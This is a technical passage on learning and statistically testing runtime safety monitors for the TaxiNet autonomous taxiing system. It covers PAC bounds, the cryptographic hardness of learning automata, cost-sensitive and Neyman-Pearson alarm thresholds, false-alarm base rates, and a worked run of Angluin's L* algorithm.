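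Relaxing the form of the answer can make learning much easier. TaxiNet had two known hazards, shadows on clear afternoons and skid marks, so a natural monitor raises an alarm when either of two lists of conditions holds. Pitt and Valiant proved that learning such a pair of lists is NP-hard in general if the learner must answer with a pair of lists. It becomes easy if the learner may answer with a longer formula made of many two-part conditions, all of which must hold. Every pair of lists has an equivalent formula of this kind. However, the class of these formulas is larger, so learning needs more traces. For the 35 TaxiNet questions, it needs about 170,000, compared with about 8,150 for pairs of lists.

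Kearns and Valiant showed that no such change of form makes DFAs efficiently learnable in general, if common assumptions in cryptography hold. Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In the RSA cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a number with the public key, but nobody knows an efficient way to decrypt it without the private key. An eavesdropper can make as many training examples as she likes by encrypting random numbers and labelling each result with the last bit of the original number. Earlier work shows that if she could learn to predict that bit from the encrypted number even slightly better than chance, she could decrypt whole messages.

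The target in this learning problem is nevertheless simple, because a small circuit containing the private key computes it. Kearns and Valiant simplify the circuit further by adding repeated squares of the encrypted number to each example. These reveal nothing, because the eavesdropper can calculate them herself. The circuit then becomes a Boolean formula of moderate size, and a construction by Pitt and Warmuth reduces learning such formulas to learning DFAs. A polynomial-time learner for DFAs would therefore break RSA. Its output could take any form that classifies a trace in polynomial time, and would need to be only slightly more accurate than guessing.

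The result rules out an algorithm with a guarantee for every DFA, but it does not show that useful monitors are hard to learn. The hard automata grow with the length of the trace and encode arithmetic on large numbers, which has little to do with skid marks. A computer could try all 312.5 million machines with five states and two observations.

Some classes of rules are easy to learn in every case. One is the class of rules that raise an alarm when every condition on a list holds. To learn such a list, the algorithm in *Occam's Razor* starts with all conditions and their opposites and deletes each one that some unsafe trace violates. It never deletes a condition that belongs on the list, so the learned rule is at least as strict as the true one and can err only by missing alarms. If the list describes safe conditions instead, the same algorithm can err only by raising false alarms, which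 suits a safety monitor better. The chapter also proves that decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules, are efficiently learnable.

Kearns and Valiant note that Dana Angluin's algorithm learns DFAs in polynomial time from random examples and membership queries, so the queries provably help. But *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that finite unions and intersections of DFAs remain hard to learn even with membership queries, under similar assumptions. A monitor made of several small automata, any of which can raise the alarm, is an intersection of this kind, because a trace is safe only if all of them accept it.

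### Testing one finished monitor

The bounds so far apply before training and cover every monitor the learner might return. Once it has returned one, the engineers can test that monitor on fresh traces. Only one monitor is then in question, so $|H|$ drops out. By Hoeffding's inequality, its test error is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

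Estimating a monitor's error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 independent traces. The number is the same whether the monitor is a list of conditions, a DFA with 6,144 symbols or a neural network with a billion weights.

It is also a worst case, which allows for a true error near 50%. If the error is around 2%, about 750 traces give roughly the same precision. If the monitor makes no errors on 299 test traces, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its true error is below 1%, since a monitor with a higher error would pass with a probability below $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) compares such testing to inspecting randomly chosen items from a large shipment.

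The engineers must not use the test traces to build the monitor. If they train 20 monitors and keep the one that does best on the test set, they have used the test set for learning. They can allow for this by replacing $2/\delta$ with $40/\delta$ in the formula, which raises the requirement to about 33,400 traces, or they can test the chosen monitor again on a new set.

A test usually gives the more useful guarantee in practice. Learning bounds must hold for the worst-case target and distribution, so a monitor trained on far fewer traces than they require may still be very good, and a test can show this. But a monitor can also fail the test, and by then the simulations have already been run. Learning bounds help to decide beforehand how large a hypothesis class the available runs can support. With one trace from each of 500 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the error bound for a monitor that fits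 every trace is 4.8% for five-state DFAs over two observations and 8.6% for the lists of conditions. For the 6,144-symbol DFAs, the bound is far above 100%.

With a complete probabilistic model of the system, one can prove a monitor correct instead of relying on sampled traces. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a prototype that proves monitors correct on $10^{22}$ traces, far more than anyone could sample. The proof is relative to the given model, so it may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

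### Overlapping windows

All these formulas assume the traces are independent, but a monitor that misclassifies one window of a run will probably misclassify the neighbouring windows too. In the earlier example, 500 runs gave 38,000 windows. If the windows were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the test error within 0.7 percentage points of the true error at 95% confidence. Using the number of runs as the sample size instead gives a margin of 6.1 points.

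The actual precision is somewhere in between. If the errors on two windows from the same run have an average correlation of 0.5, the 76 windows of a run are worth about two independent ones, and the whole set is worth just under 1,000. The engineers don't know the correlation in advance, and it depends on the monitor.

The simplest fix is to treat each run as one sample. For a test, the engineers can calculate the share of wrong verdicts in each run and average these shares. The shares are independent across runs and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The test then needs 18,445 runs, where 243 would have seemed enough. At 30 seconds each, that is 154 hours of taxiing, which is feasible in a simulator but would be very expensive with an aircraft. For training, the engineers can apply the learning bound to one random window from each run.

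A long run can replace many short ones if the influence of the system's past fades quickly enough. *PAC-Learning & Monitoring*, by Kaushik, Konstantin and colleagues, studies the favourable case of a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current one. Each time the chain returns to a state, its next transition is drawn independently, so even a single run contains independent samples. At every step of the run, their monitor outputs an interval that contains the quantity of interest with probability $1-\delta$. The monitor must be able to observe the state, but TaxiNet's true position is hidden. In their slides, they list systems with longer memory, changing behaviour or partly hidden decisions as open problems.

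### Searching for failures

When VerifAI searches for failures, its runs are not independent and are not drawn from the Scenic program's distribution. Torfah and colleagues also mention adding unsafe traces to a passive learner's training set. They note that active learners usually need less data but have weaker statistical guarantees.

An exact learner keeps its PAC guarantee when counterexamples found by search are added to its random traces. Suppose the table contains 2,417 random traces and any number of correctly labelled counterexamples. A monitor that fits the whole table also fits the random traces, and the bound for five-state DFAs follows from those traces alone. The counterexamples can only help, by ruling out more monitors. An agnostic learner may lose the guarantee, because extra unsafe traces can change which monitor has the fewest errors.

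It can instead weight each trace by how much more often the Scenic program would produce it than the search does. If the search visits rainy mornings a tenth as often as the program, each of those traces counts ten times. Calculating the weights requires the probability that the search picks each trace, which adaptive samplers often can't supply. The search must also cover every region. Large weights make the estimate noisy. With weights of up to 10, the test above would need 100 times as many traces under Hoeffding's inequality, or 1.8 million.

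Chen and colleagues keep the search and still get a guarantee. They check programs with a tool that looks for unexplored paths, because random inputs almost never reach some paths. If a path requires two 64-bit numbers to be zero, for example, a random input takes it with probability $2^{-128}$. They let the tool explore a batch of $k$ paths, restart it from scratch, and repeat. The paths within a batch depend on each other, but the batches are independent draws from one distribution. Applied to a monitor, 299 batches without an error would show, at 95% confidence, that a new batch contains an error with a probability below 1%. With 50 runs per batch, that takes 14,950 runs. The guarantee covers what the search tool would find, which may be more reassuring than a random test but isn't an error rate in service.

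The simplest approach for most teams is probably to train on whatever traces are useful and then test the finished monitor on new runs from the unmodified Scenic program. This requires a separate test set.

### From the simulator to the runway

A test on simulated runs measures the monitor's error in the simulator. Its error in service may differ, partly because the mix of conditions may differ. The Scenic program makes it rain in a third of the runs. Suppose the monitor errs on 1% of all traces, and only in rain, so its error in rain is 3%. At an airport where it rains 60% of the time, its overall error would be 1.8%. If the engineers know the local weather, they can test each condition separately and weight the results by how often each condition occurs, but measuring the error in every condition to within one percentage point takes up to 18,445 traces per condition.

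Differences between simulated and real images, or between simulated and real steering, are harder to correct. If the probability of every set of labelled traces differs by at most $\gamma$ between simulation and service, the error in service is at most $\mathrm{err}(M) + \gamma$. But nobody can measure $\gamma$ for camera images on a real runway. The engineers need labelled traces from real operation, and unsafe ones are rare and dangerous to collect. Conformal prediction, which sets alarm thresholds from a separate calibration set, also needs calibration data that resemble the data in service.

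Torfah and colleagues discuss settings where there is no environment model to correct, because the other agents and objects are largely unknown and nobody can write a Scenic program for them. They propose looking for an assumption on the sensor readings under which the system is safe, and describe the work on this as very preliminary.

### A monitor that changes its own data

In the training runs, TaxiNet steers throughout. With a monitor installed, the safe controller takes over at each alarm and later hands the aircraft back, perhaps at a position and angle that TaxiNet alone would seldom have reached. The distribution of traces then depends on the monitor's own verdicts. However, the safe controller does not act before the first alarm, so the probability that an aircraft violates the requirement without any earlier alarm is the same with and without the monitor in control. The engineers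 can estimate this probability from ordinary runs and need new data only for what happens after the first alarm.

To get these data, they can simulate the whole system with its monitor and safe controller, which VerifAI supports, and search for failures. Torfah and colleagues suggest giving the learner the missed alarms and false alarms from this search. Each change to the monitor changes the distribution again, so an error rate measured for the old version doesn't apply to the new one. The final version needs its own test, with 299 complete runs if none fails and more if some do.

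False alarms are harder to count than missed alarms. If the monitor raises an alarm and the aircraft stays on the runway under the safe controller, the alarm may have prevented a violation or may have been unnecessary. In a simulator, engineers can check by returning to the moment of the alarm and letting TaxiNet continue, which takes a second simulation for each alarm. They can't do this on a real runway, so records from service will show most missed alarms but leave the false alarm rate largely unknown.

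## Weighing missed alarms against false alarms

If 0.1% of traces are unsafe, a monitor that never raises an alarm errs on only 0.1% of traces. It meets a PAC requirement of $\varepsilon = 1\%$ with certainty, before anyone has run a simulation. The problem is that the error rate combines two very different mistakes. Write $\pi$ for the share of traces that are unsafe. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe traces on which the monitor stays silent, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of safe traces on which it raises an alarm. Then

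$$\mathrm{err}(M) = \pi \cdot \mathrm{miss}(M) + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{false}(M).$$

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, use this decomposition to explain why minimising the overall error can leave a large error on the rare class. An overall error of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon/\pi$. If 0.1% of traces are unsafe, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001%. Learning the five-state DFAs over two observations then requires 2.4 million traces instead of 2,417.

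Nesterini and colleagues tested several learning methods on 400 simulated runs, 69 of them unsafe, in which a self-driving car follows another car. Two older methods labelled every run safe, so they were 83% accurate but detected no violations. The team's own method, which sets a separate penalty for each kind of error, detected 53 of the 69 unsafe runs on average.

### A threshold from two costs

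Suppose a missed alarm costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$. If a trace is unsafe with probability $p$, an alarm costs $(1-p)\,c_F$ on average and silence costs $p\,c_M$. The alarm is cheaper exactly when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the threshold is 50%, which is the majority rule. If a miss is 100 times as costly, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that the best decisions depend on a single number, here the ratio of the two costs. Engineers therefore only have to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, without putting a price on a violation.

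Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 traces are unsafe, and the full set divides into four groups by the risk that a trace is unsafe: 1,000 traces with a risk of 60%, 4,000 with 7%, 15,000 with 0.6% and 80,000 with about 0.04%.

| Groups that trigger an alarm | Missed alarms | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | 400 | 400 | 800 | 40,400 |
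| 60% and 7% | 120 | 4,120 | 4,240 | 16,120 |
| 60%, 7% and 0.6% | 30 | 19,030 | 19,060 | 22,030 |
| All | 0 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |

The monitor with the fewest errors raises the alarm only on the riskiest group and misses 40% of the unsafe traces. If a missed alarm counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best monitor makes five times as many errors but misses only 12% of the unsafe traces.

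Costs are easy to get wrong if they don't all start from the same baseline. Elkan's example is a dataset of loan applications. Its cost table charges a bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. An alarm in TaxiNet likewise interrupts the taxiing whether or not it was necessary. Let the interruption cost $a$ and a violation $v$, and suppose the safe controller prevents a share $s$ of the violations it is called in for. An alarm then costs $a + p(1-s)v$ and silence costs $pv$, so the alarm is worthwhile when

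$$p > \frac{a}{s\,v}.$$

With $v = 100a$, the threshold is 1% for a perfect safe controller and 2% for one that prevents half of the violations. A less effective controller justifies fewer alarms because each alarm is less likely to prevent a violation.

Feng and colleagues note that assigning costs is sometimes difficult or even immoral, and that experts often cannot supply them. One common fallback sets the ratio of missed-alarm cost to false-alarm cost equal to the ratio of safe to unsafe traces. If 1% of traces are unsafe, the cost ratio is 99 and the threshold is exactly 1%, so the monitor raises the alarm whenever the risk is above average. This is convenient but unrelated to harm, since the relative cost of a missed violation would rise about tenfold if violations became ten times rarer.

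### Putting the costs into training

Shifting the threshold requires a monitor that outputs a probability. If a learner produces only verdicts, engineers can weight each class in training so that the learner minimises $c_M$ times the missed alarms plus $c_F$ times the false alarms. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that class frequencies and costs affect this problem only through the ratio $\pi c_M / ((1-\pi)c_F)$. If 1% of traces are unsafe and $c_M/c_F = 99$, this ratio is 1, the same as with equal numbers of safe and unsafe traces and equal costs.

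Changing the number of traces has the same effect as weighting them. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of safe traces by $p^*/(1-p^*)$ moves a learner's built-in threshold from 50% to $p^*$. A threshold of 1/101 means keeping one safe trace in 100, which throws away most of the data. Duplicating the unsafe traces keeps the data, but Feng and colleagues warn that it lengthens training and can cause overfitting. They also describe SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between neighbouring ones. This is risky for a safety monitor because a point between two unsafe traces may be safe, or may be a trace that no run could produce.

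Weights don't affect every learner equally. A decision tree learner first grows a tree by choosing questions that separate the classes, then prunes it. Elkan shows that class frequencies barely affect the usual criteria for choosing questions. Pruning, however, is highly sensitive to these frequencies. When unsafe traces are rare, the standard learner C4.5 often prunes the whole tree to a single leaf that predicts "safe". Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost-based threshold to the probabilities at the leaves.

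Those probabilities need smoothing first. Laplace smoothing gives a leaf with $k$ unsafe traces out of $n$ the estimate $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A leaf with 40 safe traces and no unsafe ones gets an estimate of 2.4%, so it raises the alarm at a threshold of 1/101. With no unsafe traces, a leaf needs at least 99 safe ones to avoid raising the alarm. This is reasonable, because 40 safe traces are weak evidence that the risk is below 1%.

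Other learners produce probabilities that are systematically wrong. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat all features as independent within each class, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank the examples correctly. Elkan recommends finding the best threshold for them by experiment.

Probabilities distorted by a search for failures can also be corrected. In the earlier example, where ten times as many unsafe runs raised a trace's risk from 7% to 43%, dividing the odds by ten restores the 7%. Elkan proves the general formula, assuming that the mix of traces within each class stays the same. A search that concentrates on rainy mornings would break this assumption.

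Torfah and colleagues used class weights for TaxiNet, but their description is ambiguous. They write that they increased the weights "corresponding to the false positives" and obtained monitors with more false alarms and fewer missed departures from the runway. A false positive usually means a false alarm, and penalizing false alarms more heavily would have the opposite effect. Their description fits the results if "positive" means that the monitor accepts the trace as safe, or if a higher weight means more tolerance. The results show that they penalized misses more heavily. Someone who followed the description literally with a standard software library could end up with a monitor that misses more departures.

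### Capping the miss rate

Engineers who can't name a cost ratio may still be able to say what miss rate they would accept. Neyman–Pearson classification, which takes its name from a theory of statistical tests, caps one error rate and minimises the other. For a safety monitor with cap $\alpha$, the task is

$$\min_M\ \mathrm{false}(M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{miss}(M) \le \alpha.$$

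The solution is again a threshold on $p$, now set by the cap. In the example with four groups, a cap of 5% requires alarms on the three riskiest groups, which gives a miss rate of 3% and a false alarm rate of 19%. The cost rule would choose the same monitor for any cost ratio between about 166 and 2,700. A cap therefore implies a cost ratio, which is worth calculating because the engineers may not agree with it.

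If the threshold is lowered only until the miss rate in the data falls to the cap $\alpha$, the true miss rate may still exceed $\alpha$, because such a threshold is about as likely to be too high as too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 artificial datasets and a cap of 5%. The true rate exceeded the cap in about half of them, and cross-validation did no better.

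Their remedy is to hold out $n$ examples of the class whose errors matter most, here the unsafe traces, and to set the threshold with a safety margin. The monitor may miss at most $m$ of them, where $m$ is the largest number that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a monitor with a true miss rate of $\alpha$ would miss $m$ or fewer. With 1,000 held-out traces, $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the monitor may miss 4 of them. Allowing 10, which is 1% of the sample, would break the cap with probability about 58%. The stricter limit requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. The method works with any learner that outputs a score, but it requires independent traces.

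Tong and colleagues also applied it to data on mass killings by states, where only 60 of 6,365 records preceded a mass killing. If half of the 60 are held out, a monitor that catches all 30 can be shown, at 90% confidence, only to miss at most 7.4% of such cases. With the best of three learners, they found a 20% cap on missed alarms reasonable for an analyst who wants a false alarm rate of at most 40%. A safety team with 60 unsafe runs would face similar limits.

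A cap on the miss rate can never hold with certainty, because the true error rates are unknown. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) describes a bound that holds with high probability as the best one can hope for. According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), a learner that simply minimises training errors under the exact cap cannot guarantee that its false alarm rate approaches the best possible one as the data grow. If the miss rate may slightly exceed $\alpha$, a PAC guarantee can hold for both errors at once.

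### Separate guarantees for the two errors

A test of a finished monitor can bound each error rate separately. The earlier test, in which the monitor makes no errors on 299 independent traces, also bounds the miss rate at 1% with 95% confidence, but only if all 299 traces are unsafe. If only 0.1% of traces are unsafe, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a 74% chance of passing the earlier test, which is the chance that 299 random traces include no unsafe ones.

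Doctors use a simple version of this calculation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After $n$ operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

If each run yields one trace, collecting 299 unsafe traces takes about 6,000 runs when 5% of runs are unsafe, and about 300,000 when 0.1% are. At 30 seconds per run, that is 50 hours of simulated taxiing in the first case and 104 days in the second. Searching for unsafe runs would find 299 much sooner, but the bound would then apply to the kinds of failure that the search tends to find.

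A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires no misses on 299 unsafe traces. Allowing one miss requires 473 traces, and allowing two requires 628. The engineers have to choose how many misses to allow before testing, since extending the test after each miss would weaken the guarantee.

The false alarm rate is much easier to bound because safe traces are plentiful. About 5,700 of the 6,000 runs are safe, which is enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within 1.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. Both statements hold together with at least 90% confidence.

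Small tests leave both the missed-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate uncertain. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) evaluated FAME, which generates monitors from written temporal logic formulas rather than learning them, in the CARLA simulator. The formula required a network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.6% for the true rate, so the result is consistent with up to 36 false alarms per 1,000 such drives. (The upper limit is above the $3/100$ given by the rule of three because their interval is two-sided.) The interval assumes that they didn't use these scenarios to tune the monitor's thresholds.

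In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network violated the requirement 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of these violations. By the same kind of interval, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%. In both missed cases, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so a rule about detected pedestrians did not apply, and lowering a threshold would not have helped. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that no actual pedestrian may be classified as a statue, but a monitor on the road would need another sensor to identify which objects are pedestrians.

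### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of traces are unsafe and the monitor errs on 5% of each class. Among 10,000 traces, it raises 95 correct alarms on the 100 unsafe ones and 495 false alarms on the 9,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} = 16\%.$$

The main cause is the low base rate, the share of traces that are unsafe. If only 0.1% were unsafe, less than 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. At the original base rate, detecting every unsafe trace would raise the share of correct alarms only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. The problem doesn't show up on a test set with equally many safe and unsafe traces, where 95% of the alarms would be correct.

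False alarms also accumulate over time. A monitor that gives one verdict per second and has a false alarm rate of 1% produces an average of 36 false alarms per hour of safe operation. In the earlier example of a run with 76 windows, it would raise at least one false alarm in 53% of safe runs if the windows were independent. To keep that share at 5%, the rate per window would have to be below 0.07%. Because the windows overlap, false alarms cluster and affect fewer runs, but the average number of alarmed windows stays the same.

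Many evaluations count a run as flagged if any of its windows triggers an alarm. This helps detection, since the monitor has several chances to detect a developing violation, but it also makes the false alarm rate per run rise with the length of the run. Nesterini and colleagues used this rule for the older methods in their comparison. Their car-following runs lasted 1,748 steps on average, which gives 1,734 windows of 15 steps. If the windows were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag 82% of safe runs of that length.

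Requiring several alarmed windows in a row removes many isolated false alarms, but it also delays real alarms. With a prediction horizon of 5 steps, requiring three consecutive alarms uses up two of those steps.

### Whether a monitor may ever miss

In verification, a monitor designed never to miss is called *sound*. It stays silent only when the system is safe, but it may raise false alarms. Torfah and colleagues reject soundness as a general aim. They consider sound monitors too conservative because, as noted earlier, people start to ignore frequent alarms. They would accept both kinds of error and treat misses as more serious.

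They cite no study for the claim about people, but the base rates make it plausible. An operator who has learned that 84 of 100 alarms are false has good reason to doubt the next one. This effect, known as alarm fatigue, can make a cautious monitor less safe in practice. If a sound monitor raises so many alarms that the operator acts on only 60% of them, 40% of violations go unanswered. If another monitor misses 5% of violations but the operator acts on 90% of its alarms, only 14.5% go unanswered.

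The argument from alarm fatigue is weaker when no person has to respond to the alarms, as with the automatic switch in the Simplex architecture. Fatigue still matters if the safe controller is a person, which Torfah and colleagues consider for TaxiNet, or if annoyed operators can turn the monitor off.

When a miss would be catastrophic, the cost rule leads towards a sound monitor. If a miss could destroy a full aircraft and a false alarm causes a minute's delay, the cost ratio might be a million, and the threshold about one in a million. Simulations can't show that a trace's risk is that low, because this would take about three million safe runs with the same trace. The monitor should then raise the alarm unless there is some other proof of safety, as a sound monitor does. A finite sample alone can't provide that proof, so it has to come from a verified model of the system or from strong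 assumptions, such as that the true safe conditions form a simple list. Monitors that deliberately overestimate risk, like the Markov monitors of Skurka and colleagues, are a compromise.

However, false alarms can be dangerous. Yang and Wang give the example of a car that brakes suddenly on a clear motorway. Suppose an unnecessary emergency stop has probability $q$ of causing an accident as bad as the one the monitor is meant to prevent. An alarm then reduces the danger only if $p$ is greater than $q$. If $q$ is 1 in 10,000, a monitor that reacts to a risk of 1 in a million makes the car less safe, even ignoring delays and inconvenience.

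The right threshold therefore depends heavily on what the safe controller does. Stopping an aircraft on an otherwise empty runway is fairly harmless, so a very low threshold makes sense there. On a motorway, the same threshold could cause accidents. Yang and Wang describe a milder response, in which the vehicle slows down, increases its distance to other traffic and alerts the driver. If this response does a tenth as much harm as an emergency stop and prevents as many violations, its threshold can be a tenth as high. A monitor could then use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping.

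### Measuring the whole system

The miss rate and the false alarm rate describe the monitor alone. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, apply three measures of what a monitor contributes to the system it watches:

- *Safety gain* is how much safer the system becomes with the monitor.
- *Residual hazard* is the danger that remains despite the monitor.
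- *Availability cost* is how much useful operation the monitor prevents.

In their benchmark, each image counts equally. The safety gain is therefore the share of all images with a correct alarm, the residual hazard the share with a missed one, and the availability cost the share with a false alarm:

$$\mathrm{SG} = \pi\,(1-\mathrm{miss}), \qquad \mathrm{RH} = \pi\cdot\mathrm{miss}, \qquad \mathrm{AC} = (1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{false}.$$

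Unlike the two error rates, these quantities reflect how common violations are.

Salvi and colleagues compared monitors for a network that detects objects in photographs taken from cars. The monitors used the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality to predict whether the network would make an error. Their own monitor uses fuzzy rules, which compare the current conditions with a few typical situations and allow partial matches. In the stricter of two tests, only hazardous errors counted, those where the network missed a stopped car ahead. The last column below is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

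| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazards detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% | 85% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% | 0% |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability. For hazardous errors, the table supports only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor had by far the lowest availability cost, but it detected no hazards and left the highest residual hazard. They attribute the low safety gain to having already restricted the network to conditions in which it is reliable, which left little to improve. But the neural network monitor detected most of the hazards under the same restriction.

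None of the other monitors did well either. A monitor that raises alarms at random flags hazards and safe images at about the same rate, here roughly 40%. Naive Bayes did no better than chance, and the decision tree did worse. The neural network detected 85% of the hazards but raised false alarms on 77% of the images.

Under the cost rule, these figures show that the monitors achieved little. The neural network monitor is worth having only if a missed hazard is at least 160 times as bad as a false alarm ($0.7686/0.0048$). Above a ratio of about 260, it would be better to raise the alarm on every image, which amounts to not using the object detector. Below 160, no monitor in the table is better than having none.

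These limits are rough because the percentages correspond to only about a dozen hazardous images among more than 2,000. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the sums range from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the monitors were probably not all tested on the same images.

The three measures also leave out what happens after an alarm. A correct alarm counts as a hazard removed, even if the safe controller reacts too late, and a false alarm counts as reduced availability but never as the cause of an accident. Counting violations in simulations of the complete system with and without the monitor would include both effects.

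## Learning by querying a simulator or a model

A passive learner has only the traces that the simulations produced. When the trace $cm$ was removed from the seven-trace table, a second three-state automaton fitted the remaining traces equally well. An active learner could have asked for the label of $cm$. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that membership and equivalence queries together are enough to identify any DFA exactly. The number of queries grows only polynomially, although finding the smallest DFA for a fixed table is NP-hard.

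Her algorithm, L\*, sends both kinds of query to a "teacher", which can be a person, a simulator or any other program. If the teacher rejects a proposed DFA, it returns a counterexample.

### The observation table

L\* writes the answers into a table. Each row is the beginning of a trace and each column is an ending. The cell holds the correct verdict on the two joined together, 1 for alarm and 0 for no alarm. The upper part of the table contains beginnings that may represent states of the DFA, and the lower part contains every extension of these by one observation. If two rows differ, their beginnings must lead to different states, because some ending gives them different verdicts. The learner assumes for now that beginnings with equal rows lead to the same state.

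The learner can read a DFA off the table once two conditions hold:

- The table is *closed* if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If one doesn't, some transition leads to a state that is still missing, and the learner moves that beginning to the upper part.
- The table is *consistent* if any two beginnings with equal rows in the upper part still have equal rows after one more observation. If they don't, one state would have two different successors, and the learner adds a column that separates the two beginnings.

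Each distinct row in the upper part then becomes a state. The row of the empty trace is the start state, and observation $a$ leads from the row of $u$ to the row of $ua$. A state raises the alarm if it has a 1 in the column for the empty ending.

### A complete run

Suppose the correct TaxiNet monitor raises an alarm at a skid mark ($m$) and withdraws it only after two clear observations ($c$) in a row. The learner starts with the empty trace, written $\epsilon$, as its only beginning and only ending. It queries $\epsilon$, $c$ and $m$ and receives 0, 0 and 1. The table is not closed, because no row in the upper part contains a 1. The learner therefore moves $m$ to the upper part and queries $mc$ and $mm$, which both require an alarm.

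The table is now closed and consistent, and gives a two-state DFA that raises an alarm at the first skid mark and never withdraws it. The learner submits this DFA in an equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample $mcc$, which should not cause an alarm.

L\* adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the upper part, here $mc$ and $mcc$, and asks about the new extensions $mcm$, $mccc$ and $mccm$. Now $m$ and $mc$ have equal rows, but one more $c$ turns them into $mc$, which requires an alarm, and $mcc$, which doesn't. The learner adds the column $c$ and fills the gaps with five more membership queries:

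| Part | Beginning | Ending $\epsilon$ | Ending $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | $mc$ | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | $mcc$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | $c$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | $mm$ | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | $mcm$ | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | $mccc$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | $mccm$ | 1 | 1 |

The upper part has three distinct rows, so the new DFA has three states: no recent marks (00), on marks (11), and one clear observation since the last mark (10). A clear observation leads from 11 to 10, and another leads from 10 to 00. Any skid mark leads to 11. The teacher confirms this DFA. The whole run took 13 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries.

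### What depends on the teacher

Let $n$ be the number of states in the smallest correct DFA. Different rows always belong to different states of that DFA, so the table never has more than $n$ distinct rows. Every counterexample forces the next proposal to have at least one more state, because the refuted DFA was the smallest that agreed with the table. L\* therefore needs at most $n$ equivalence queries, and it ends with the smallest correct DFA. With $k$ possible observations and counterexamples of length at most $\ell$, it asks at most

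$$(k+1)\,\bigl(n+\ell(n-1)\bigr)\,n$$

membership queries. A large alphabet is still expensive. For a five-state monitor over the 6,144 symbols of the coarse TaxiNet data, the table needs a row for every state and symbol, which means at least 30,720 queries. (Newer algorithms improve on L\* in other respects. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe one called L# as performing about as well as highly optimised versions of L\* with less implementation effort.)

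The guarantee fails if the teacher confirms a wrong DFA. If the teacher in the example had accepted the first proposed DFA, the aircraft would never have returned to TaxiNet after its first skid mark.

The teacher may also have to do most of the searching. Suppose that exactly one of the $2^{20}$ traces of 20 yes-or-no observations requires an alarm. L\* first proposes a DFA that never raises an alarm, and the teacher must find the one exception among about a million traces. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that the learner loses this help if it may only propose monitors that raise the alarm on exactly one trace. A wrong proposal may then rule out only that trace, so the learner may need $2^{20}-1$ queries.

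*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) points out that testing alone can't answer an equivalence query about a black box unless the engineers know an upper limit on its number of states. If the target and the proposal have at most 10 states each, any difference between them shows up on a trace of at most 18 observations. The teacher can check all 524,287 such traces when there are only two possible observations, but with 6,144 possible observations, even two-state machines would require checking about 38 million traces.

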